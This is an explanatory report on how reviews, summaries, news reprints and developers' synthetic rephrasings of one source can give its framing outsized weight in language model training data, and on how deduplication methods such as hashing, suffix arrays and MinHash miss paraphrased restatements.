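# How paraphrases, summaries and reviews of one source can amplify its framing in language model training data

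## The question and the terms it needs

A large language model learns most of what it can write from a huge collection of text called its training corpus. An influential book or essay can appear in that corpus both directly and through many reviews, summaries, translations and rewrites that repeat its framing in other words. It is an open question whether this repetition gives the one source as much influence on the model as hundreds of separate sources would have.

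In an invented example, a historian publishes a book that blames the collapse of a canal company on its engineers for ignoring the spring floods. Three hundred reviews, summaries and study guides repeat the book's argument. Thirty other historians, working from the company's papers and without the book, blame the financing. A corpus that includes all of these texts has 301 that blame the engineers and 30 that blame the financing, although only one person did the research behind the 301.

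In this report, the book is a *source text*, the original that other texts restate. A *derivative text* takes its main content from a source text, and a *derivative cluster* is a source text together with all its derivative texts in a corpus. Membership depends on where the content came from, so the cluster includes even a hostile review that spends eight paragraphs laying out the book's argument and two attacking it. It excludes a historian's article that reaches the book's conclusion from the archives alone.

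### Why repeated text pulls harder

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of a model's training. Developers split the corpus into tokens (words or pieces of words), and at each point in a text the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token. The loss is close to 0 if that probability was close to 1, about 0.7 if it was 0.5, and about 4.6 if it was 0.01. The training program then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to lower the average loss, in which a passage that occurs ten times is counted ten times.

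Suppose the words "The canal failed because of its" occur 330 times in the corpus, followed by "engineers" 300 times and by "creditors" 30 times. Let p be the probability that the model gives to "engineers" and 1 − p the probability it gives to "creditors". During training, each occurrence of "engineers" raises the model's score for that word in proportion to 1 − p, and each occurrence of "creditors" lowers it in proportion to p. These changes cancel when 300(1 − p) = 30p, so p settles at 300/330, or about 0.91, which is the share of the occurrences that are followed by "engineers".

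The same holds for any context. As Izzo (2026) explains in *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, a model free to represent any function would reach the lowest possible loss by giving each next token this probability:

count(context followed by token) / count(context)

Real models only approximate this. Izzo compared the ratio with the output of the Pythia models, which have 70 million to 12 billion parameters, on strings drawn evenly from bands of length and frequency. The match was almost perfect for about 20% of the strings, and the best matches were mostly boilerplate with one fixed continuation. For strings that occurred only once or twice, the models often spread their probability over many continuations instead of concentrating it on the one in the corpus. The match was poor even for some very frequent strings. Among strings with at least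 10,000 occurrences, the fit tended to be worse when the continuations in the corpus were more varied (a rank correlation of 0.81 in the largest model). A contested question also has several continuations, so the ratio may be a rough guide there. But the poor matches that Izzo prints are mostly short scraps of code and markup, and the fit improved with longer contexts.

According to *Know When You're Wrong* (2026), a paper on models' confidence, pretraining makes a model's probabilities reflect frequencies in the data, which gives well-calibrated confidence if the data are representative of the task. Although the canal corpus is a fair sample of what people have written about the canal, it is a poor sample of what historians have independently found.

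The ratio counts exact strings, but reviewers seldom copy whole sentences. If three hundred reviews word the book's thesis in three hundred different ways, each wording is a separate context with a count of one, and the formula doesn't add those counts together. Any adding up has to happen inside the network, which uses the same weights for every context and may respond similarly to different wordings.

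### Three grades of duplicate

How much wording two texts share therefore makes a difference. Here is one sentence from the invented book with a duplicate of each grade.

| Text | Wording |
|---|---|
| Original | The canal failed because its engineers ignored the spring floods. |
| Exact duplicate | The canal failed because its engineers ignored the spring floods. |
| Fuzzy duplicate | The canal failed because its chief engineers ignored the heavy spring floods. |
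| Semantic duplicate | Nobody who designed the waterway had planned for high water in April, and that ruined it. |

An exact duplicate of a text has the same wording. A fuzzy duplicate shares most of the wording, but some words are changed, added, dropped or moved. A semantic duplicate has the same content but shares little of the wording.

Real corpora contain many examples of the first two grades. In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) found a 61-word sentence about wedding design that appears 61,036 times in C4, a widely used web corpus. Their examples of near-duplicates include two flight advertisements that differ only in the cities, countries, months and number of flights. They also note that people rarely express the same idea in identical words unless one text derives from the other or both quote a shared source. Identical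 wording is therefore good evidence that two texts share an origin. A paraphrase removes that evidence, so software that compares wording will usually miss the connection.

Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, describe a document as a meaning plus a surface form. Semantic duplicates have the same meaning but different surface forms, and translations are the standard example. They treat meaning as layered, from broad topic to fine detail, so two texts can match at one level and differ at the next. This description fits summaries, which keep a book's thesis but lose most of its details. Kazdan and colleagues add that what counts as a duplicate depends on the model, since a weak model may treat a text and its translation as unrelated.

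"Semantic duplicate" describes a text's similarity in meaning to another text, while "derivative text" describes its origin. The archival historian who happens to agree with the book may write a near-perfect semantic duplicate of its thesis without drawing on it. A hostile review draws nearly everything from the book but may duplicate only half of it. Comparing two texts for meaning therefore cannot show which, if either, came from the other.

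### Framing and fact

The thirty dissenting historians reject the book's *framing*, which is its choice of what to treat as the problem, the causes and the stakes, and of what vocabulary to use. They may still accept every date, flood level and sum of money in the book.

Media scholars have argued for decades over what "framing" means, and the survey *Structuring the Space of Perspectives* (2026) repeats an older warning that it is "notoriously slippery" to define. One of the most cited definitions is Robert Entman's from 1993, quoted in *Semantic-based Unsupervised Framing Analysis (SUFA)* (2025). He wrote that to frame is to "select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them ...", thereby promoting a particular definition of the problem, reading of its causes, moral judgement or remedy. *Computational frame analysis revisited* (2025) distinguishes equivalency framing, which puts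 the same facts in different words (a 90% survival rate, a 10% death rate), from emphasis framing, which highlights different aspects of an issue. Derivative texts mostly carry emphasis framing.

Two texts about AI, both published in April 2025, make a good real example. *AI 2027* is a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, and *AI as Normal Technology* is an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. Later that year the two groups listed their points of agreement in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk. Both expected AI to matter at least as much as the internet and to match human experts on most existing benchmarks within a few years. They also agreed that nobody had solved alignment, the problem of training AI to behave as people intend. But Kokotajlo's group sees current systems as the forerunners of machines that outdo people at virtually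 everything, and considers the automation of AI research the event to watch. Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity, whose effects depend on how fast people and institutions can adopt it.

Someone who read only one of the two would learn many of the same near-term facts but come away asking different questions. The groups also make conflicting predictions about the longer run, some of which will turn out true or false, so they differ in more than framing. Framings usually come mixed with forecasts like this. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor observe in a guide to the essay that one worldview is hard to understand from inside another.

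Framings also survive correction better than facts do. A reviewer can check the canal book's dates against the archive and fix them, but the corrected review will still be about engineers. Even a critic who insists that the engineers *did* plan for floods has accepted that engineers are the topic. Because no answer key exists for framings, counting a model's errors isn't enough to find its bias towards one, and measuring that bias requires a baseline.

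### What counts as too much weight

The engineering story appears in 301 of the 331 texts, or 91%, so a model that repeated it nine times in ten would reflect the literature accurately if every document counted equally. But it comes from only one of the 31 independent sources, about 3%. *Overweighting* means influence beyond what a source would have if its whole derivative cluster counted as one source, so its baseline is the share of independent sources.

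The philosopher Alvin Goldman gave the classic argument for counting this way. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks what a novice should make of a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. On a Bayesian view, learning that expert X believes a hypothesis H should move the novice by this ratio:

P(X believes H, if H is true) / P(X believes H, if H is false)

Learning that a second expert, Y, agrees multiplies it by another:

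P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is true) / P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is false)

If Y follows X blindly, both probabilities in the second ratio are 1, and the novice learns nothing new from Y. The same is true if Y agrees with X 80% of the time, whether or not X is right, because 0.8/0.8 is also 1. The error from ignoring this grows quickly with the number of followers. If the guru's word multiplies the odds by 2, a novice who treats ten followers as independent and equally informative witnesses will multiply the odds by 2 to the eleventh power, or 2,048, instead of 2.

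Under Goldman's argument, a review still adds evidence if the reviewer works through the author's reasons, looks for objections the author missed and still agrees, because that reviewer might have caught a mistake. Some of the three hundred canal reviewers surely did this, so the cluster deserves more than one vote, though probably far fewer than 301. Counting it as one is a strict convention that makes the excess measurable. Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, goes further and argues that Goldman's principle about non-independent opinions is not true in general. He offers a qualified defence of going by the numbers.

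A simpler reason to give weight to the number of reviews is that people choose what to review. Three hundred writers thought this book worth their time, and most books get no such attention. Builders of training corpora similarly treat copying as a sign of quality. *FineWeb2* (2025), a web corpus covering over a thousand languages, removed duplicates and then repeated some of the remaining documents up to ten times, based on how many copies each originally had. The training mix described in *K2-V2* (2025) repeats widely copied web documents three to ten times, although its developers call duplication "only an indirect indicator of quality". But in most of the languages the FineWeb2 team checked, texts with no copies and texts with the most copies both tended to be of lower quality. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026), a corpus of European Portuguese, caps the weight of very large clusters of copies because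 these are usually spam or boilerplate.

An experiment by Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025), in *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, separates the merit of a copied document from the effect of its copies. They trained models with 7 billion parameters on different selections from one web corpus, all of the same size, and averaged the scores over 22 tasks:

| Selection | Average score |
|---|---|
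| Groups of duplicates kept or dropped whole, so that many copies remain | 34.1 |
| One copy of every document, then a random sample | 41.7 |
| One copy each of documents with at least seven duplicates | 45.8 |

Much-copied documents were better training material than average, but the copies themselves did harm. A corpus builder can act on both findings by using popularity to choose which documents to include, but not how many times to include each one. The *xGen-small Technical Report* (2025) describes a related approach, in which the developers record how often each document occurs and use that count as one quality signal among many.

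All of this evidence concerns copies and near-copies. In these results, "quality" means that a text is useful for training or passes a filter, but a page that hundreds of sites repost can be well written and still be wrong. The results also don't show how much weight a *framing* deserves when hundreds of people discuss it in their own words.

### The chain of links

For the canal book to get the weight of hundreds in a finished AI assistant, five things have to be true.

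1. Derivative texts are common in training corpora.
2. Deduplication, the removal of repeated text before training, leaves most of them in.
3. Training treats them as repetition, so that their pushes on the weights add up much as the pushes of copies would.
4. That repetition shifts what the model says about the subject, including how it frames it.
5. The shift survives post-training, the later stages that turn the pretrained model into an assistant.

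Amplification reaches users only if every step works. If a filter removed the reviews, or if the network learned the three hundred wordings as unrelated strings, the book would influence the model about as much as a single text would, however famous it was. If post-training replaced the model's way of talking about canals, users would never notice the amplification, even if every earlier step had worked.

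No known study follows a single derivative cluster through all five links, and the evidence for a link often comes from experiments on something slightly different. Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, note that even aggressively deduplicated corpora still contain paraphrased templates and pages with redundant meaning, which bears on the second link. However, their experiments measured the harm from repeating identical documents, in models of up to 344 million parameters. Kazdan and colleagues also used exact repeats in their training runs, as a worst-case stand-in for semantic duplicates, because they could not train models large enough to recognise semantic duplicates. Such results apply to reviews and summaries only to the extent that training on them affects the weights as training on exact copies would.

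## Where restatements of one source come from

Derivative texts are common in training corpora. People write them as reviews, summaries, study guides, encyclopedia articles and translations. People also use chatbots to turn existing pages into new ones, and developers have one model rewrite documents for training another.

### Reuse by people

News is a good place to measure reuse because articles carry dates and many outlets print the same agency's reports. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) randomly sampled 200,000 English articles from 2017 to 2019 from CC-News, a public archive of news pages. They split the first 2,000 characters of each article into overlapping runs of five words, and counted two articles from different outlets as near-copies if they shared about 60% or more of their combined runs. By this test, 18.9% of the articles had a near-copy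 at another outlet. The true share is probably higher, because the sample held only about 28% of the archive and so missed many matching articles.

The near-copies formed 12,243 groups. Most of these (7,550) covered only two outlets, and 165 covered between 11 and 50. The researchers also sorted 150 matched pairs by the reason for the match, using labels that an AI assistant drafted and two of them partly checked. They attributed 52 pairs to news agencies, 40 to papers with the same owner, 22 to other syndicated material and 8 to press releases. Another 27 were false matches caused by boilerplate such as login pages.

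All of this is exact or fuzzy duplication. To test rewording, Metales and colleagues had three language models rewrite the same 200 articles as a different newspaper might report the story, keeping every fact. The software that detected 92% of lightly edited reprints detected none of the 600 rewrites, so the 18.9% probably leaves out most articles that reworded a report from elsewhere.

Older work suggests that many news articles restate other sources. A 2008 study that Metales and colleagues cite found that most press articles in UK national newspapers relied wholly or mainly on agency copy or public-relations material. Researchers also built the METER corpus to study reuse by journalists. It distinguishes verbatim, rewritten and new text, according to *An Exploration of Verbatim Content Republishing by News Producers* (2018).

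Articles that reuse a source's text don't always keep its framing. *Rewrite the News* (2026) traced sentences from foreign agencies' reports into articles by the Slovenian agency STA. Most of the reuse was in the middle of articles, and openings seldom matched. Since the opening of a news story usually sets its angle, an STA article could report a foreign agency's facts with its own framing.

In other cases, restatements do seem to repeat the source's slant. In *Same Change, Different Meaning*, Kaliutau (2026) cites a 2014 study by Petroc Sumner and colleagues of news about correlational health research. It found that 81% of news stories overstated a causal claim when the university's press release had done so, compared with 18% when the release had not. The study was observational, so some of the gap may arise because certain kinds of research are easier for both press officers and journalists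 to exaggerate.

Copies of a wire story appear quickly and mostly share its wording, while texts about a book can accumulate for decades and use new wording from the start. Texts about a book also vary in how much of it they include, from a translation with the whole argument to an encyclopedia article that may give the book two sentences next to its rivals. The news figures make it plausible that derivative text is common, but they don't show how large the canal book's cluster would be.

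### Pages written by language models

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* that by August 2026 about 24% of web pages contained text that AI had written or edited. They ran AI detectors on 5.1 million pages from 71 snapshots of Common Crawl, the public web archive from which developers take much of their pretraining data. Detectors sometimes flag human writing or miss machine writing, so the researchers corrected for both errors. They estimated the first error rate using pages from before 2022, when language models wrote very little web text, and the second using texts of known origin.

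The share was 32.8% for pages only in English, 17.0% for pages with no English, and about 6% on .gov and .edu sites. Among sites grouped by their position in the web's network of links, the most central had the lowest share (11.6%) and small peripheral sites had the highest (27.5%). A corpus builder who prefers institutional sites would therefore take in much less of this material than one who samples evenly.

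Other estimates range from 10% to 50%, partly because they count different things. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) used a single detector on random samples of English pages from Common Crawl. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) took the earliest Internet Archive version of pages and tested the longest paragraph of each. *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, by the marketing firm Graphite, averaged the results of three detectors on 55,400 English articles.

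| Estimate | Sample | Share with AI text |
|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | All pages, August 2026 | 24% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages, July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | The same, only pages newer than ChatGPT | Over a third |
| Dolezal and colleagues | New English pages, first half of 2025 | About 35% |
| Graphite | New English articles, early 2026 | About 50% |

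Pages written before ChatGPT existed dilute the first two figures. The estimate for newer pages relies on pages that carry a publication date in their code, and these may not be typical. Only about 10% to 15% of pages have such a date, according to the Pew Research Center, where Bestvater's team works.

One team found 10% and another 32.8% for English pages in the same archive a month apart, a gap that dilution doesn't explain. Visokay's team left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of text and corrected for AI writing that the detectors missed, while Bestvater's team reported the pages that one detector flagged. These choices probably account for some of the difference, but a threefold gap is a reason not to rely heavily on any one number. The categories are also blurring, since many articles no longer come purely from a person or a machine, as Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers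 online* (2026) points out.

More importantly for the canal book, none of these percentages is a share of *derivative* text. A detector estimates whether a model wrote a page, not what the model wrote it from. When Graphite tested its own detectors, it had GPT-5 condense published articles to 100 words each, then had three models write full articles from the summaries. On average, each detector missed fewer than 2% of these new articles, but nobody could identify the original articles from its output.

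A model can also write about the canal from what it learned in training, without being given a source. If it already tends to blame the engineers, its pages will add more text blaming them to the next corpus, and a search for the book's title may never find those pages.

Dolezal and colleagues found some evidence that machine-written pages resemble one another more than other pages do. The average cosine similarity between the embeddings of two pages was 0.070 for AI pages, about a third higher than the 0.053 for other pages. Both values are close to zero, so two random pages from either group are nearly unrelated. The result is consistent with AI pages covering a somewhat narrower range of content, but it doesn't show that they share sources.

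### Developers who rephrase their own data

Developers rephrase because good text is scarce and training on the same documents many times brings diminishing returns. The details vary, but a typical pipeline goes like this:

1. Pick documents, often with a classifier that scores their quality.
2. Split long documents into passages, because models tend to drop detail from long inputs.
3. Prompt a language model, often a fairly small one, to rewrite each passage in several styles, such as an encyclopedia article or a list of questions and answers.
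4. Throw out faulty results, such as incomplete or very short ones.
5. Mix the rewrites with the original documents and train on both.

*Nemotron-CC* (Su, Kong and colleagues, 2024) describes how NVIDIA used a model with 12 billion parameters to rewrite web documents for a corpus of 6.3 trillion tokens, of which 1.9 trillion are synthetic. The model rewrote low-quality documents once, in the style of Wikipedia, to clean them up. It rewrote the best documents in five forms: a Wikipedia-style version, a set of questions and answers, a condensed version, an extract of the knowledge in the text, and a list of key facts. NVIDIA did not rewrite the documents of middling quality. The model produced about 1,540 billion synthetic tokens from the 451 billion tokens of top-rated text, or 3.4 for each original token. NVIDIA also appended the questions and answers to the passage they came from, so that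 version repeats the original wording.

Suppose all 331 texts about the canal were in the top group and developers added five rewrites of each. The 301 texts in the book's cluster would become 1,806, the 30 dissenting articles would become 180, and the engineers' share would still be 91%. Rephrasing changes the balance between accounts only if developers rewrite one side more than the other, for example because the classifier scores professional book reviews above dense archival papers.

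Later projects have used the method widely. NVIDIA's follow-up corpus includes synthetic question-and-answer pairs translated into 15 languages. *BeyondWeb* (2025) describes targeted rephrasing that helped produce a 7-trillion-token training set, and reports that the quality of the rephrasing model doesn't predict the quality of the data. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) compares prompts, generator models and source texts, and uses the best combination to build a rephrased corpus of 486 billion tokens. The developers of *K2-Horizon* (2026), a family of open models from Abu Dhabi, generated about 10 trillion synthetic tokens for pretraining, but not all of this is restatement, since some of it is worked mathematics, code and planning exercises.

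The Chinese company Moonshot AI describes rephrasing for factual knowledge in its *Kimi K2* (2025) report. Its pipeline rewrites a document passage by passage and then checks each result against the source for agreement in meaning. The developers tested three ways to train an early version of the model on the same Wikipedia text, and scored it on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions:

| Training text | Passes over the text | Correct answers |
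|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 23.8% |
| One rephrasing | 10 | 27.4% |
| Ten rephrasings | 1 | 28.9% |

The model learned more facts from ten different wordings than from ten passes over the original. When the developers extended the method to other large collections, they rephrased each collection at most twice.

A more systematic measurement of what paraphrases are worth comes from much smaller models. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, took documents from an open corpus and had a model with 1.7 billion parameters write up to 16 paraphrases of each. The styles were questions, FAQ, table, and mathematics (or an encyclopedia style where mathematics didn't fit). They trained models of 14 million to 600 million parameters on the originals plus the paraphrases, and trained others on repeated originals for comparison. They then fitted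 the loss on unseen documents with this formula:

L = E + A/N^α + B/(D + ηD′)^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of original tokens, and D′ is the number of extra tokens from paraphrasing or repetition. E, A, B, α and β are fitted constants. The effectiveness η measures how much an extra token helps compared with a fresh one, from 1 (just as much) to 0 (not at all).

Paraphrases lowered the loss, but η fell as more were added, so their total value approached a ceiling. The ceiling was lower for larger models and for models that already had plenty of original text. At 20 original tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb, the fitted constants imply that unlimited paraphrasing is worth about 35 times the original corpus in fresh text for a model of 30 million parameters, but only about 0.7 times for one of 600 million. Unlimited repetition is worth about 14 times the corpus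 for the smaller model and 4 times for the larger. Paraphrasing was clearly better below about 50 million parameters, and repetition was clearly better above about 190 million. Extrapolating, Qin and colleagues expect paraphrasing to be ineffective for models of 7 billion parameters or more with large data budgets.

The two studies used different tests, which may explain why this result seems to contradict the Kimi K2 result, in which a far larger model gained from paraphrases. SimpleQA measures recall of facts, while Qin's team measured how well a model predicts ordinary unseen documents. Tables and FAQs from a weak model may be poor training for that.

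η also doesn't measure a source's influence. The three-hundredth paraphrase of the canal book may not improve a model's general ability to predict text, giving an η near zero, but still make the model slightly more likely to blame the engineers. Effectiveness would be low if paraphrases affect a model the way repetition does, but it could also be low because the paraphrases lose information. Exact repetition did better than paraphrases in the larger models, which suggests that some information was lost.

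### Whether rephrasing keeps the framing

Developers mostly try to preserve facts. The Nemotron-CC prompts require the model to keep concrete details such as numbers, and *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) describes a rewriting model rewarded for staying faithful to the source document. A faithful rewrite of a passage about the engineers will usually still be about the engineers. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) describes web rephrasing in which a model either polishes a document or turns it into questions and answers, and neither method adds the historians who blame the financing. Kimi K2's developers did prompt for "different perspectives", which might vary the emphasis or only the imagined reader.

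Rewrites can also be shorter than their originals. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026), Wikipedia-style rephrasings averaged 708 tokens, while documents in the source corpus averaged 1,243. Shortening probably removes qualifications and side cases more often than the main thesis.

Research on summaries gives some idea of how often framing changes. In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025), most of the models changed the framing of interviews and product reviews in 14.5% to 16% of cases, and one small model did so in 34.5%. But that study defines framing as whether a text is positive, negative or neutral, which is closer to tone than to the choice between engineers and financing. In *Frame In, Frame Out*, Pastorino and Moosavi (2025) compared news summaries from 27 models with human-written ones and found that the models' summaries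 often contained more framing. They measured only whether framing was present, so their results don't show whether a summary kept the article's framing.

Automatic checks can miss changes in how strongly a text makes its claims. Kaliutau took 80 short passages and changed one qualifier in each, such as "some streams" to "all streams". When the rest of the passage stayed the same, one model judge, DeepSeek V4 Flash, wrongly accepted 12 of 73 altered passages as having the same meaning as the originals. When another model had reworded the rest of the passage, DeepSeek accepted 60 of 77. The other three judges also did worse on the reworded passages. Giving DeepSeek a short list of things to check, including certainty, frequency and scope, cut its errors to 1 in 78.

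In a large cluster, the direction of the changes matters more than their number. If some rewrites slightly strengthen the canal book's thesis and others slightly weaken it, the differences may roughly cancel, leaving the emphasis on engineers that the rewrites share. But the cluster as a whole will be more one-sided than the book if most rewriting models drop the same caveats.

### How to count one book's cluster

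A researcher could use an open corpus to measure the cluster of texts that restate a particular book. The K2-Horizon developers, for example, released their pretraining data and the pipelines that made it, so a researcher could look for both human-written restatements and synthetic rewrites.

The search would start with the title, translated titles, the author's name and any phrases the author coined. This finds most reviews and study guides. It also finds bookshop listings and bibliographies, which name the book without restating it, but misses texts that repeat the argument without credit.

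An embedding search can find some of those restatements. The researcher writes out the book's main claims, computes an embedding for each, and retrieves the corpus passages with the closest embeddings. This is feasible at scale, since Kazdan and colleagues embedded 192 million documents. Searching passages works better than searching whole documents because a long article may restate the book in only two paragraphs.

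Texts can have similar meanings without sharing a source, as the case of the archival historian showed. In the news experiments by Metales and colleagues, embedding models scored independent reports of an event as nearly as similar to the original report as rewrites of that report.

So a judge, either a person or a language model, has to compare each candidate with the book. Metales and colleagues tried a simple rule that counts how many of the people, places and organisations in a later report are missing from the earlier one. It separated model-written rewrites from independent reports almost perfectly, but recognised only 17% of the natural derivatives, meaning real articles from the same source. It would probably do badly on history books too, because a reviewer may mention ten other books, and an independent historian will name the same engineers because they appear in the same archives.

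A book's invented terms, choice of examples and order of argument are better clues that a text draws on it, and its mistakes are the best clues. If the book gets the date of a flood wrong and an article repeats the wrong date, the article probably draws on the book. The judge should also look for evidence or reasoning that the book lacks, and record how much of the text restates the book, so that a hostile review can count as a partial restatement.

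The judge will make errors, so people should label a random sample of the candidates by hand. The count then needs the same kind of correction that Visokay and colleagues made for AI detectors. In its simplest form this is:

true share = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

If the judge flags 35% of 1,000 candidates, catches 80% of real derivatives and wrongly flags 5% of other texts, the estimated share of derivatives is (0.35 − 0.05)/(0.80 − 0.05), or 40%, which is about 400 texts. A random sample of other documents about canals would show how many derivatives the searches missed.

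A tally of restatements should include tokens and repeat counts as well as documents, because training loss is summed over tokens. Three hundred reviews of 800 words come to 240,000 words, perhaps twice the length of the book, and they may devote far more words to its central thesis than the book does.

Metales and colleagues published a related count, but it covers news, and its 12,243 groups contain only near-copies rather than everything that draws on a source. They also caution that a group doesn't establish who copied whom. Two articles that each summarise one press release can end up in the same group as a third that copies one of them.

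## What deduplication removes and what it leaves

Nearly all deduplication methods compare wording. They remove most extra copies of a review but leave other reviews of the same book, because reviewers who use their own words share few long phrases. A few corpora are also deduplicated with methods that compare meaning, but these can't distinguish a restatement of the canal book from an independent history of the canal.

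### Identical documents and passages

Hashing is the method that needs the least computation. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short number, which is always the same for the same text and almost always different if even a comma has changed. The software computes this number for every document and deletes all but one of the documents that share a number. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, reports that this step alone cut the models' web collection from 38.7 billion documents to 12.8 billion. Much of the repetition came from the crawler visiting the same sites many times.

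A Bloom filter does a similar job in little memory. It is a long row of bits that all start at 0. Several hash functions map each piece of text to positions in the row, and the software sets the bits there to 1. If all the bits for a new piece are already 1, the piece has almost certainly occurred before, and the software drops it. *DataComp-LM* (2024) compares this with the two methods described next and chooses a Bloom filter that checks both paragraphs and documents. *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025) makes the same choice, partly because the filter uses little memory.

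Hashing whole documents misses a reprint with a new footer. In 2021, Lee and colleagues used a suffix array to find passages repeated in documents that otherwise differ. The software joins the corpus into one string, lists every suffix (the text from each position to the end) and sorts the list alphabetically. For the word "banana", the sorted list is a, ana, anana, banana, na, nana. The sequence "ana" occurs twice, and the two suffixes that begin with it, "ana" and "anana", are next to each other in the list. In a corpus, suffixes that begin with the same passage are also next to each other, so a single pass through the list finds the repeats. When two documents shared a passage of at least 50 tokens (a little under 40 words), Lee and colleagues cut the passage from one of them and kept the rest of that document.

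The Olmo 3 team used a similar method to remove repeated passages of at least 500 bytes, or roughly 80 English words, while keeping at least one copy of each. This cut 14% of the text left after the earlier steps.

If thirty reviews quote the same 60-word paragraph of the canal book, Lee's method would cut the quotation from all but one text, while the Olmo 3 version would keep every copy because the quotation is too short. Both would keep the reviewers' own sentences about careless engineers.

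### Near-copies

MinHash finds documents that share most of their wording, even if small changes run all the way through them. It treats each document as a set of short word sequences, often every run of five consecutive words. The similarity of two documents is their Jaccard similarity:

s = (runs found in both documents) / (runs found in at least one of them)

Comparing every pair among billions of documents would take too long, so the software estimates s from short signatures. A hash function gives each run a number, which in effect puts the runs in random order, and the software keeps only the smallest number for each document. Every run in a pair of documents is equally likely to have the smallest number in the pair. Their minimums match only if that run occurs in both documents, so the probability of a match is s. The software repeats this with many hash functions and stores each document's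 minimums as its signature.

It then divides each signature into b bands of r hashes and flags two documents if all r hashes agree in at least one band. A given band matches with probability s^r, so the chance of a flag is:

1 − (1 − s^r)^b

In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) used 14 bands of 8 hashes to target documents at least 75% similar in a 15-trillion-token web corpus. Two documents with similarity s match on any one band with probability s^8. For s = 0.8, that is about 0.168. The chance that no band matches is 0.832^14, or about 0.08, so the software flags the pair about 92% of the time. For s = 0.2, s^8 is 0.00000256, and the software flags the pair about 0.004% of the time.

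Lee and colleagues used 450 bands of 20 hashes, as did *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023). This needs 9,000 hashes per document instead of 112, but it gives a sharper cut-off at about the same similarity:

| Jaccard similarity s | Chance of a flag, 14 bands of 8 | Chance of a flag, 450 bands of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.004% | practically 0 |
| 0.5 | 5% | 0.04% |
| 0.6 | 21% | 1.6% |
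| 0.75 | 77% | 76% |
| 0.8 | 92% | 99.5% |

Lee and colleagues checked each flagged pair again and counted it as a duplicate only if the two documents' edit similarity was above 0.8, meaning that changing less than a fifth of the tokens would turn one into the other. Penedo and colleagues skipped that check. They linked flagged pairs into groups, so that A and B belong together if both match C, and kept one random document from each group.

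A paraphrase has a low s even when it follows its source closely. Suppose the canal book contains this passage:

> The canal failed because its engineers ignored the spring floods. They built the locks for a dry summer, and floods carried the gates away in the first wet April.

A reviewer writes:

> According to this account, the canal failed because its engineers had no plan for high water. Their locks suited a dry summer, but the first wet April swept the gates away.

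The reviewer has kept the argument, the order of events and much of the vocabulary. The book's passage has 23 five-word runs and the reviewer's has 26, but they share only two: "the canal failed because its" and "canal failed because its engineers". That makes s = 2/47, or about 0.04, and the chance of a flag is about one in seven billion. Comparing single words instead of runs would raise s to 15/36, or about 0.42, but the chance of a flag would still be only 1.3%, and unrelated texts about canals would also look more alike.

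Much lighter editing is enough to escape detection. Changing one word breaks all five of the runs that contain it. If someone changes every twentieth word of a long article, a quarter of its runs no longer match, s falls to 0.6, and FineWeb's settings flag the pair only 21% of the time. If they change every tenth word, the chance is about 0.2%. *Blu-WERP* credits MinHash with catching "lightly paraphrased or reordered text", but the pipeline it describes used runs of 13 tokens, so a single changed word can break 13 runs, and the paraphrasing would have to be very light to be caught. These results fit the news experiment in which Metales and colleagues' software found none of 600 rewrites.

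Differences in length also lower s. If a 2,000-word study guide consists entirely of sentences copied from a 100,000-word book, the two share only about 2% of their combined runs, and MinHash will almost never flag them. A suffix array would find the copied sentences if the passages were long enough, but it would find nothing in a study guide that paraphrases the book throughout.

### How much these methods find

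Lee and colleagues applied suffix arrays and MinHash to four well-known corpora:

| Corpus | Documents with a near-copy (MinHash) | Tokens in a repeated 50-token passage (suffix array) |
|---|---|---|
| C4, web pages | 3.04% | 7.18% |
| RealNews, news articles | 13.63% | 19.4% |
| LM1B, single sentences from news | 4.86% | 0.76% |
| Wiki-40B, English Wikipedia | 0.39% | 2.76% |

Some duplicates had already been removed from C4 and RealNews by hashing, though for RealNews only the first 100 characters of each article were hashed. LM1B's figure in the last column is low because its examples are short, with 90% under 50 tokens. In C4, most groups of near-copies were pairs, but 280 groups had more than 5,000 members and one had 250,933. Much of this text came from templates, with only place names, product names or dates changed.

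These rates are a poor guide to how much derivative text a corpus contains. Wikipedia's low rate means that its articles seldom share wording, but dozens of them could still summarise the same few books. The MinHash figures also miss some fuzzy duplicates, and researchers have found many in SlimPajama, which had already been deduplicated with MinHash.

Later dataset builders have found far more repetition in raw web data. After removing duplicates by hashing, the Olmo 3 team used MinHash to remove 23% of the remaining documents, reducing them from 12.8 billion to 9.8 billion. The team ran MinHash separately on each of 32 parts of the collection, so near-copies in different parts could survive.

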